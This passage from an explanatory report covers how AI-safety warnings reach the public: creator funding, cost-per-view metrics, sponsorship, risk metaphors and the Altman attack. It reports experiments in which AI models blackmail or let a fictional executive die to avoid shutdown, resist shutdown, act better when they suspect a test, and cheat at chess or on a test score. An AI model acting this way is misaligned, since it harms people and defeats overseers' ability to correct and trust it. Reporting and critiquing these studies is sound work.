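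Grants pay for most of Rational Animations' other work. Abramovitch first estimated the channel's costs at roughly $3.5 million. He had found $2.785 million in grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and $400,000 from the charitable fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. The channel then told him that the true total was $4,395,132. By his count, it has spent more than all the other channels in his comparison combined.

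The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and the call for a prohibition, began funding creators in 2025. The planned budget on its application form is $100,000 a month, and by spring 2026 the institute had funded 30 projects. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* is for people who already have a following, especially those who will cover AI safety repeatedly in their regular output. Its suggestions include a daily news account on TikTok and a short series on jobs from a creator who normally covers education. In September 2026 it gave priority to content about the industry's "race-to-replace", incidents involving advanced systems, and ways people could lose control of them. Every creator must disclose the institute's support. The institute also awarded $250,000 to a separate scheme to interest storytellers in the subject, which it announced in *AI Narrative Project* (2026).

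The Frame Fellowship, which Chen helped to start, trains creators. Its first fellows spent eight weeks in San Francisco between January and March 2026. *The Frame Fellowship*, the call for applications, promised flights, housing, meals, a stipend and help with production. In return, fellows had to devote 60% of the content they made during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society. The rule did not require them to reach any particular conclusion, and a fellow could meet it with videos about automation at work that never mentioned extinction or superintelligence.

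*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by Frame's founder, reports that more than 150 people applied to the fellowship and 11 took part. They made over 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 each. Afterwards 60% of the fellows received funding or contracts from groups that included ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, which suggests that in practice the fellowship is a way into paid work for the campaign groups. The founder was raising money for a second round when he published these figures, and nobody outside Frame appears to have checked them.

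The connection was closer in the second round, from 7 September to 15 November 2026. *Meet the fellows* introduces 14 people, several of whom were to work with a particular organisation for the ten weeks. An award-winning director joined Humans in Control to help build a grassroots movement, and a former product manager joined the Center for AI Safety to turn its research into popular videos. Fellows in these posts are more like press officers than independent science communicators, even if they publish under their own names.

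Akshyae Singh, who leads Frame, has also proposed buying videos in bulk. On Manifund, he asked for $55,000 to produce about 275 videos by 100 creators, or $200 a video. He expected 11 to 14 million views, at a cost of $3.90 to $5 per thousand. He compared this with $10 to $30 for ordinary advertising.

### What a dollar buys

Charity evaluators compare health programmes by how much good each dollar does, and Abramovitch and Chen wanted a similar figure for AI safety videos. They called their unit the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

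views × length of video × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

For most channels, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watch a third of a video. The last three terms, audience, fidelity and alignment, are weights. The audience weight is 1 for a viewer picked at random from the world's population and higher for more influential viewers. Fidelity measures how well an important message comes across, with the average Rob Miles video set at 1. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. Abramovitch and Chen then divided the result by the channel's cost, including the value of any unpaid time, minus its income from advertising and sponsors.

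Miles had received about $300,000 in grants over three years, so they guessed that he cost $100,000 a year, or $1 million over ten years. They estimated that people had spent 31.6 million minutes watching him, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12. His fidelity is 1 by definition, and if his alignment is also 1, the result is 31.6 × 12, or about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

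Abramovitch and Chen estimate that a dollar spent promoting an existing YouTube video buys about eight minutes of viewing. Before any weighting, a dollar spent on Miles's videos buys about four times as much. The rest of his advantage comes from his audience weight of 12. Abramovitch justified that weight by the answers to an informal survey he had run and by three people who said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Rational Animations received an audience weight of 4. With that weight, Miles would score about 126, below the 150 to 300 that Abramovitch and Chen give for good channels. They called the weights subjective and invited readers to substitute their own.

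The raw data were also uncertain. Michaël Trazzi, who makes short clips about AI, scored 18. He replied that they had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and overestimated his costs by a factor of three, and that the correct score was 389. Abramovitch said he had probably made some mistakes, but he stood by the costs because they included weeks that Trazzi worked without pay. Trazzi also said that people watch about 12% of his most popular podcasts, not a third. If one creator's corrections can multiply a score by more than 20, the ranking of channels is not very reliable. The comparison with adverts is a little more reliable, since Miles scores higher than they do even without the weights, but it still depends on a guess about what ten years of his work cost.

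Chen had a stake in the answer because Manifund had already paid for AI safety videos, as he said in his introduction, and he was considering a fellowship for creators at Mox, a San Francisco workspace linked to Manifund. Mox later told prospective backers, in *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, that each dollar it spent bought about 120 minutes of viewing.

80,000 Hours guesses that an hour watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and are probably less attentive, although most of them would never have found the website. That hundredfold range suggests how little anyone knows about the value of a view. Viewing time doesn't measure whether people became more worried, supported a new law, thought the issue more important or did anything about it. It also counts an hour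 watched by someone who already agrees the same as an hour that changes an equally influential person's mind.

### Can a sponsored science channel be independent?

The SciShow episode angered some viewers. The video *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* objects to the episode's comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project. It also accuses the industry of using talk of extinction to distract from disinformation and from its own accountability. A blogger at fromjason.xyz sees the episode as part of a plan to kill open-source AI and leave the technology to a few billionaires.

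ControlAI is unlikely to be a front for the industry, since it wants to ban the product that the leading companies are trying to build. But the critics are right that the movement and the industry share some backers. Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were also early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a more plausible version of the complaint. He fears that many campaigners are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them, though he does not think they raise the alarm in order to help the companies.

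Green replied that he wants to show his viewers a range of opinions. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", and added that he was a very optimistic person.

That is a good answer to the charge that ControlAI bought Green's opinion, because he evidently doesn't share ControlAI's. But ControlAI paid for an episode that he presented on a channel whose viewers trust him, and many of them probably took it for his own considered view. The interviews that present the other side are on a different channel, where some of those viewers will never see them.

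Disclosure helps only in part. A viewer who knows that ControlAI sponsored a video can allow for it, but seldom learns whether the sponsor only suggested the topic or met with the writer, as Miotti did at Rational Animations. Some sponsors do not want their names known. On 5 September 2026 the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about an offer she had turned down. 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that a lobbying group that would not name its funder had offered her a large sum to say that AI was about to destroy humanity. The group had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and specified how frightened she should look. She said that other people pay for optimism about AI in the same way, and that most such deals stay secret. Nobody has identified the funder, so her story does not implicate any of the groups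 named above, but it does show that not everyone who pays for warnings follows a disclosure rule like the Future of Life Institute's.

The other side has hidden its sponsors too. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a WIRED investigation into Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political fund with technology industry backers, which was reportedly paying influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a campaign group's summary of the same investigation, says that the posts ran on TikTok and Instagram without disclosure and that vendors had sought out left-of-centre influencers. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly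 favoured the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts showed no sign of a sponsor. Model Republic is not neutral either, since it is published by The Midas Project, a watchdog that hosted one of Frame's second group of fellows.

The sums are hard to compare because some of the money pays for political messages and some for product marketing. 虎嗅网 reports that Build American AI paid $5,000 a post, and that the Future of Life Institute put $8 million into advertisements calling for regulation, more than six times what its accelerator would spend in a year. Mint's *Tech giants offer up to $600,000 to promote AI* reports that Microsoft and Google have paid individual creators far more for ordinary marketing, $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. At those rates, the accelerator's annual budget would hire two or three people. Some creators refuse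 AI companies' money. Jack Lepiarz, a Renaissance fair performer with over seven million followers, turns down every offer to promote AI because he thinks the technology will make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living.

### Green and ChatGPT

In 2026 some viewers challenged Green over the line "I appreciate the pushback" in one of his videos, which they thought sounded like a chatbot. Green answered that the line was his own, but he admitted that he had been relying heavily on ChatGPT to research his scripts. He apologised on X, wrote on Reddit that his relationship with the tool was "not healthy", and said he would make videos more slowly.

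Science communicators depend on whoever summarises the research for them. Kanta Dihal, who teaches science communication at Imperial College London, told Scientific American that people can barely keep up with the volume of new science without a tool to filter it. The molecular biologist and presenter Raven Baxter prefers to ask other scientists about fields she does not know. Relying on a summary risks ordinary error on most topics, but on AI there is also a conflict of interest, because an OpenAI product may determine which facts about OpenAI's industry a presenter sees first. Viewers would see no sponsorship label disclosing this.

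### Communicators who doubt the warnings

Green has mild doubts, and the science writer Adam Becker has stronger ones. In his book *More Everything Forever*, Becker attacks the predictions of billionaires and futurists who expect to conquer death and build empires in space. He made the same case to Neil deGrasse Tyson on Tyson's podcast, StarTalk, in the episode *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*. Tyson has also had Hinton on the show.

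Tyson, an astrophysicist and probably the best-known science communicator in the United States, is not a doubter, though his jokes can make him sound like one. On 17 March 2026 he chaired a public debate on AI in New York with six panellists, including Soares and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He began by disclosing that he had joined a class action against Anthropic, which he accuses of pirating about nine of his books to train its models. He joked about extinction for most of the evening. When Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, spoke of breakthroughs in medicine, Tyson called them "the silver lining of our extinction".

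His closing remarks, in the transcript published with the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), were serious. He said that people soon stop noticing almost every advance in AI, as they have with satellite navigation, and he expected much more of this by 2030. He made an exception for AI that surpasses all human intelligence, agreeing with Soares about it. He called that branch of AI "lethal," said "No one should build it," and wanted every country to agree to this by treaty.

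Tyson was more hopeful than Soares about how a treaty would happen. He recalled that the prospect of mutual destruction had led the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate, and he trusted that governments would act as the danger from AI became more real. But both sides in the Cold War had seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city, so his comparison works only if people see similar evidence of the danger from superintelligence before anyone loses control of it.

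Six months later TMZ, the celebrity news site, stopped Tyson in New York and asked about claims that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026) opens by saying he wants "doomsday worriers to slow their roll". Further down, it reports that he acknowledged a risk of AI "taking us all over", asked for guardrails at the "edge" of the technology, and called on company heads and world leaders to prevent mutual destruction. This fits what he had said in March. Someone who read only the first line would think Tyson had dismissed the warnings, but he had already called for much the same treaty as Miotti.

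## How do communicators explain the risk?

Communicators who say, as Tyson did, that nobody should build superintelligence soon have to explain how software could kill people. The full argument involves training methods, goals that differ slightly from what developers intended, and systems that do not exist yet. Few viewers would sit through it, so communicators look for a shorter explanation.

### Gorillas, tigers and a missile

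Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) calls one version of the worry "the gorilla problem". Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. Max Tegmark uses zoos as his example. In his interview with The World, he asked whether the humans or the tigers were in the cages, and answered that the smarter species had locked up the less smart one.

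These comparisons show that a system could harm people without hating them, as a farmer harms gorillas by clearing their forest. Communicators also use them to answer viewers who ask exactly what a superintelligence would do. Tegmark said that hunters shoot lions even though lions do not understand how a rifle works. That answer is a little convenient, because it lets the speaker avoid describing any mechanism that a critic could check.

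These comparisons leave out both engineering and motive. Developers train AI models, test them and discard the versions they dislike, which gorillas never did with humans. Russell and LeCun disagree about whether developers can do this well enough. Tegmark's other example was the "North American black rhino", by which he presumably meant the western black rhino, an African subspecies that is now extinct. Poachers killed those animals because people would pay for the horn. Intelligence made the killing possible, but Tegmark's comparison does not explain what reason a superintelligence would have to harm people. Russell's coffee robot is probably less memorable, but it is a better explanation because it includes a motive. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then fetch the coffee.

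When an interviewer asked whether humans could just pull the plug, Tegmark replied that nobody can unplug a heat-seeking missile flying at their plane. But a company that wanted to switch off its own AI system would control the building and the electricity. The missile is a fair comparison only if the system has already escaped its owner's control, and sceptics doubt that this would happen.

### Scenarios and odds

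Some communicators explain the risk through detailed stories. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research while China steals one of its models. In late 2027, staff find signs that their newest system is working against them, and a small committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and AI has killed almost everyone by 2030. In the other, it slows down and people keep control, though only a few hold power. The video channel AI in Context based its first film on the scenario. When 80,000 Hours announced the channel's next film, about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", it described the method as "high production storytelling".

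A scenario can show how the race leads to disaster better than a table of payoffs can, because viewers watch people who are worried about safety decide to carry on. A scenario with dates also commits its writers to claims that others can check. The drawback is false precision. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood from any cause anywhere in North America. That can't be true, because the second category includes the first. Adding detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

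Viewers should treat *AI 2027* as one example of how things could go. This does not make the danger unlikely, since other routes might lead to the same end. The year was also uncertain. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely date, but thought a later one more likely than not. Retellings can leave out such qualifications. Drew Spartz of Species, who told creators that stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion", ends one of his videos by promising a scenario that shows "exactly how" a superintelligent model could take over.

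The shortest explanation of the risk is an expert's stated probability, such as Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that the chance of extinction within 30 years was 10% to 20%. From such figures, the public can correctly learn that some very well-informed people think the risk is far too high to accept. The figures look like measurements, but nobody can check Hinton's the way we can check a weather forecaster's. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, we can count whether it rained on about ten of them. Hinton has also said that his own estimate would be above 50%, and that he lowers it to allow for colleagues who disagree.

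A communicator can also choose which expert to quote. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, cites Russell for the claim that concern about the risks is the consensus among the field's leading experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Both could be true, since someone can be concerned about a danger without thinking it imminent, but each on its own gives a very different impression of the field.

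### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Jeffrey Ladish advised creators at the Frame Fellowship's closing event to drop technical terms such as "mesa-optimizer", which means a trained model that itself pursues a goal, possibly a different one from the goal its developers intended. When he talks to strangers in bars and airports, he says "I think we might all die." This is clear, and "think" and "might" convey his uncertainty, but it doesn't explain why he believes it. Listeners who hear only that sentence can do little except decide whether to trust him, whereas knowing what a mesa-optimizer is would let them ask whether today's models have goals of their own.

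Spartz told the same audience that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped at first, then became a hit with 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with the plain word "murder". *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, which appears to be his own reference list for the video, still has the old wording. Fabio's *An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown*, which retells the script on a website for programmers, probably uses the video's later title. Nobody tested the two titles side by side, so the new word may not explain all of the growth.

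*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email for an invented firm, often with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive named Kyle was about to shut it down and replace it, and that Kyle was having an affair. In some versions, other emails suggested that colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail Kyle in 96% of runs. Among five leading models from different companies, the lowest rate was 79%.

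The word "murder" comes from a more extreme scenario, in which the model screened the firm's emergency alerts and could cancel any it classed as unimportant. Kyle was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen, and an automatic call for help had to pass through the model. On average, the models cancelled the call about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

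So Spartz did not invent the finding, and Salib, a law professor, also uses the words "murder" and "homicide". The problem is the word "literally". According to the transcript copied on the blog Playing in the World Game, *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), the narrator says within seconds that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee". He soon calls the experiment a "sting operation" and describes each "scenario", so an attentive viewer will realise that it was a test, but he never plainly says that Kyle did not exist. The old title had the same problem, because the blackmail victim was a character in a story the researchers wrote, not a researcher.

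Spartz's change of title also moved attention from the stronger result to the weaker one. Many companies want AI to handle email, but few would let a chatbot cancel calls for an ambulance, as in the server room scenario. Salib thinks it especially likely that models recognised that scenario as a test. Even if they did, the result is not necessarily reassuring, because Anthropic found that its models misbehaved less when they suspected a test. The narrator says Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of runs when it took the blackmail scenario for a test and 55% when it took it for real. But the researchers sorted those runs by what the model had written about its situation, so the suspicion may not have caused the better behaviour.

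The video's most misleading claim is probably that the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail. The narrator is right that nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but the scenario strongly hinted at it because it contained a threat, a secret and no other way out. The video's source list cites Anthropic's appendix in support of the claim. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) cites the study's supplementary materials, apparently the same document, for nearly the opposite point. Anthropic acknowledged there that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

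Summerfield and his co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They compare such studies to research in the 1970s on whether apes could learn sign language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They argue that a language model can play many roles, and that playing a gangster convincingly does not make an actor likely to be violent at home. They say they want stricter experiments because they take the danger seriously.

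This criticism has limits. When Anthropic ran a comparison in which nothing threatened the model, no model blackmailed anyone, so the behaviour was a response to the conflict in the story. Even if a model is only playing a role, any blackmail it sends from a real email account will be real. The experiment showed that leading models in 2025 could devise blackmail without instructions and would often carry it out when they had few alternatives. By the narrator's figures, an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut the rate for Claude Opus 4 from 96% to 37%, which is still far too high. The experiment did not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, or that the models want to survive. Even in the Hugging Face breach, by OpenAI's account, the agents were only trying to score higher on a test.

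The video's other claims vary in accuracy. The narrator says that OpenAI's model o3 cheated at chess by rewriting the file that stored the position, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this, since o3 attempted it in 74% of games. He also says that AIs "will resist being shut down" even when ordered to allow it, but the experiment found only that models sometimes did so. He lists "Claude Sonnet" among the models that most often took the lethal step of cancelling the call. This must refer to another version, and he leaves out the one that never cancelled it.

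Summerfield and colleagues also object when researchers write that models "understand" or are "willing", and the narrator goes further, saying that the models knew they were committing murder. Such words may matter less than critics fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States articles about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without wording that made the systems sound human. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, including whether humans might lose control of it and whether safety testing works. The human-sounding wording had little or no effect on their answers. Another group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially. Participants read for less than an hour, so the experiment did not test the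 effect of years of such language. But it suggests that the word "murder" influences viewers mainly by presenting AI as dangerous, and much less by making it sound like a person.

### Fear, and something to do about it

The transcript of the Species video ends with a plug for the next video. The narrator mocks the companies' plan to have weaker AI systems watch stronger ones, and includes a clip of a scientist saying we must solve these problems before it is too late. He suggests nothing that viewers could do.

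Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, gives a reason to think this is a mistake. In an influential theory from 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they judge their efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating. For example, a smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung may ring a helpline if the poster gives a number, but may just look away if it doesn't.

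Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals in 2015, and their findings support the theory's advice better than its warning. Frightening messages usually worked, and they worked better when they included a statement about what people could do. But the researchers found no sign that leaving it out made a message backfire. Most of the papers were about things one person can do alone, such as getting vaccinated. Nobody can make superintelligence safe by changing their own habits, so a viewer has to believe that many people acting together could make a difference, which is harder to promise in a video.

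Some communicators try to show that action is possible. After talking about tigers and lions, Tegmark cites the ban on human cloning as a precedent and says "We can do it again." ControlAI works with creators on videos that have titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The trick is presumably to write to a lawmaker through the group's website. Almost anyone could do that, so the request meets half of Witte's second condition. But the title greatly exaggerates how well the action works, since one email will not save anyone's life. A viewer who notices the exaggeration may distrust the warning as well.

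There seems to be no estimate of how many current videos suggest anything viewers can do. In *Rage against the machine?*, Schwarz and Unselt (2024) classified YouTube videos about AI from 2018 by threat and efficacy. They found four frames: high threat, high efficacy, a balance of the two, and no threat. The last two were the most common. The videos were mostly positive or neutral about AI, and Schwarz and Unselt judged that they neither covered the risks adequately nor explained how society should respond. The typical 2018 video was therefore too calm, which is a different fault from that of the Species video. However, these videos predate ChatGPT and most of the channels that specialise in AI risk.

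Newer figures may come from UC Davis, where the sociologist Tina Law has built a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025. She wants to know who appears in them as an expert and how those experts explain the technology. So far she has described only a first look at the videos, which found lessons on machine learning, tips for starting a business with AI, videos by AI companies and some generated entirely by AI. Her team was still labelling a small sample by hand to prepare for sorting the rest automatically.

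### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Critics of alarming language fear it will make some people give up and a few turn violent. Their main example is from 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco before dawn. Nobody was hurt. Less than two hours later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he threw the bottle and then threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill everyone inside. According to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, the federal complaint describes a document in his possession that warned of "our impending extinction", named technology leaders and advocated violence.

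Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said in July he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, and that a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. At that point no court had ruled on what he did or why.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, responded within days. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, quotes him as saying that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He called "doomers" one extreme and people who promise everyone a beachside home the other. The Philadelphia Inquirer summarised his position as blaming the doomers for the attack, which is somewhat stronger than the words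 Angelo quotes. Altman had first pointed to a critical magazine profile of himself. According to Metro Weekly's *Sam Altman's Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026), he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" but also called much of the criticism of his industry sincere and valid. The RealClearMarkets opinion piece *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) went much further and accused "AI doomers" in general of turning to violence.

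Some evidence links the suspect to the warnings. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he published six long posts between January and March. In one, he compared building superintelligence to meetings between civilisations, which have often ended in conquest and genocide. This is similar to Tegmark's comparison with an alien invasion. He wrote that the choice "has already been made for us", asked whether people should just let it happen, and praised a warrior willing to kill for his ideas. An account in his name had also posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

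If he wrote all this, he had accepted the argument about extinction and decided that ordinary politics could not help. Witte's theory predicts that most people in that position will avoid thinking about the threat rather than attack anyone. One man's case cannot show whether the warnings made him dangerous or whether, in a psychotic state, he would have taken up some other cause.

PauseAI was the group most directly accused, because Moreno-Gama had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had posted 34 messages in about two years, had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. A moderator had warned him about one message, which PauseAI calls ambiguous. The Decoder quotes a December message in which he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI argues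 that frightened people look for ways to act, and that without peaceful campaigns there would be more "isolated, desperate individuals". This fits the research on efficacy and may well be true of most people, but Moreno-Gama had found a peaceful campaign and, if the charges are right, carried out the attack anyway.

Others made the same complaint about the industry. A writer at Gizmodo argued that AI executives had long used frightening predictions partly as a sales tactic and were now telling everyone else to calm down. Fast Company Middle East quotes Altman as once writing that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't answer Lehane, because a warning could be dangerous whoever gives it.

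The other evidence is weak. Fast Company Middle East cites a survey by the research firm Narravance in which 17.5% of American adults called violence against Musk justified after reading bleak stories about AI and unemployment. The article mentions no comparison group. In an earlier Narravance survey, from March 2025, when Musk was working for the Trump administration, nearly 32% said that his assassination would be justified, so the later figure is no evidence that the stories made people more violent. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people and released them without formal charges, and no motive is known.

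Anger about AI can also turn violent without any talk of extinction. A city councilman in Indiana who had supported a data centre said that someone fired 13 bullets into his home and left a sign reading "no data centers".

Even an accurate warning about a real danger will frighten some unstable people, so the chance of violence cannot settle whether scientists should give one. It is a better argument against telling people that disaster is certain or that nothing lawful can prevent it, since nobody knows either claim to be true. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a similar response to the attack. The speaker thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that preventing radicalisation has to be an "active, ongoing effort".

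## Do warnings raise concern, and do they draw it away from present harms?

Critics called the extinction warnings a distraction long before anyone blamed them for violence. In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's comparison of the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two of the editorial's complaints. The first is that talk of all-powerful machines makes countries race to build them, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

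Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. In their view, AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also think language models cannot reason at all, so they consider time spent on extinction wasted. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted her as calling the companies' alarms "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

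"Distraction" can mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about biased software. It can also mean that regulators, journalists and donors spend too much of their limited time and money on extinction. Hanna and Bender are mostly concerned about regulators, but the experiments have mostly tested what ordinary people worry about.

### How unlikely does a disaster have to be?

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, responded to *Nature* with a rule from risk management that he shortens to "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply this rule when they treat many people with chest pain as possible heart attack patients, knowing that most will be fine.

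Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard for acceptable risk. It has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per ten million flights. He thinks a technology that could wipe out humanity should be no riskier than that. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths. So critics who want to set the danger aside must be almost certain that it isn't real, and Price says *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that certain. He takes no side on how large the risk is.

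Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Price uses the case to answer people who say that nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe. He argues that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed estimates. But he admits that the engineers had designed the part they expected to fail, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence.

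Philosophers call one objection to this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging". If a tiny probability of an enormous loss must always be taken seriously, then anyone can win any argument by inventing a large enough loss. Price thinks the objection is reasonable in general but irrelevant here, since the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer to someone who accepts figures like Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% as meaningful, but it will not persuade Hanna and Bender, who think the figures come from hype.

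Even if Price is right, the distraction hypothesis could still be true, because a danger that deserves attention may also draw it away from other problems that deserve it. Price thinks people should care about both kinds of risk and that regulation has to deal with both. Brauner and Chan (2023) took the same position in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for *Time*. But this is advice, and people may not follow it.

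Swoboda and colleagues examined each premise of the argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, and found the argument largely unsupported. In 2024, for example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction had distracted politicians. But a few laws cannot show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also think the release of ChatGPT explains the surges in both AI investment and worry about AI, so the worry need not have caused the investment. They concede that some trade-offs exist, since removing biased text from training data might help with present harms but do nothing about extinction. One of the seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute.

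### Five headlines

An experiment can make that comparison, at least for individual readers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three such experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice.

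Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short opening text. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits.

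The warnings raised concern about existential risk. Participants rated AI's capability to cause it from 1 to 5, and those who had read the warnings gave ratings averaging 0.28 points higher than the control group's in Study 1 and 0.25 points higher in Study 3. A gap of 0.28 points is 7% of the scale's range. It would result if, for example, 28 in every 100 people raised their rating by one point and the rest did not change theirs. This is a small effect, but participants had read only five headlines.

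The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines would lower ratings of present harms. These are the differences from the control group:

| What participants rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Difference | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
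| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
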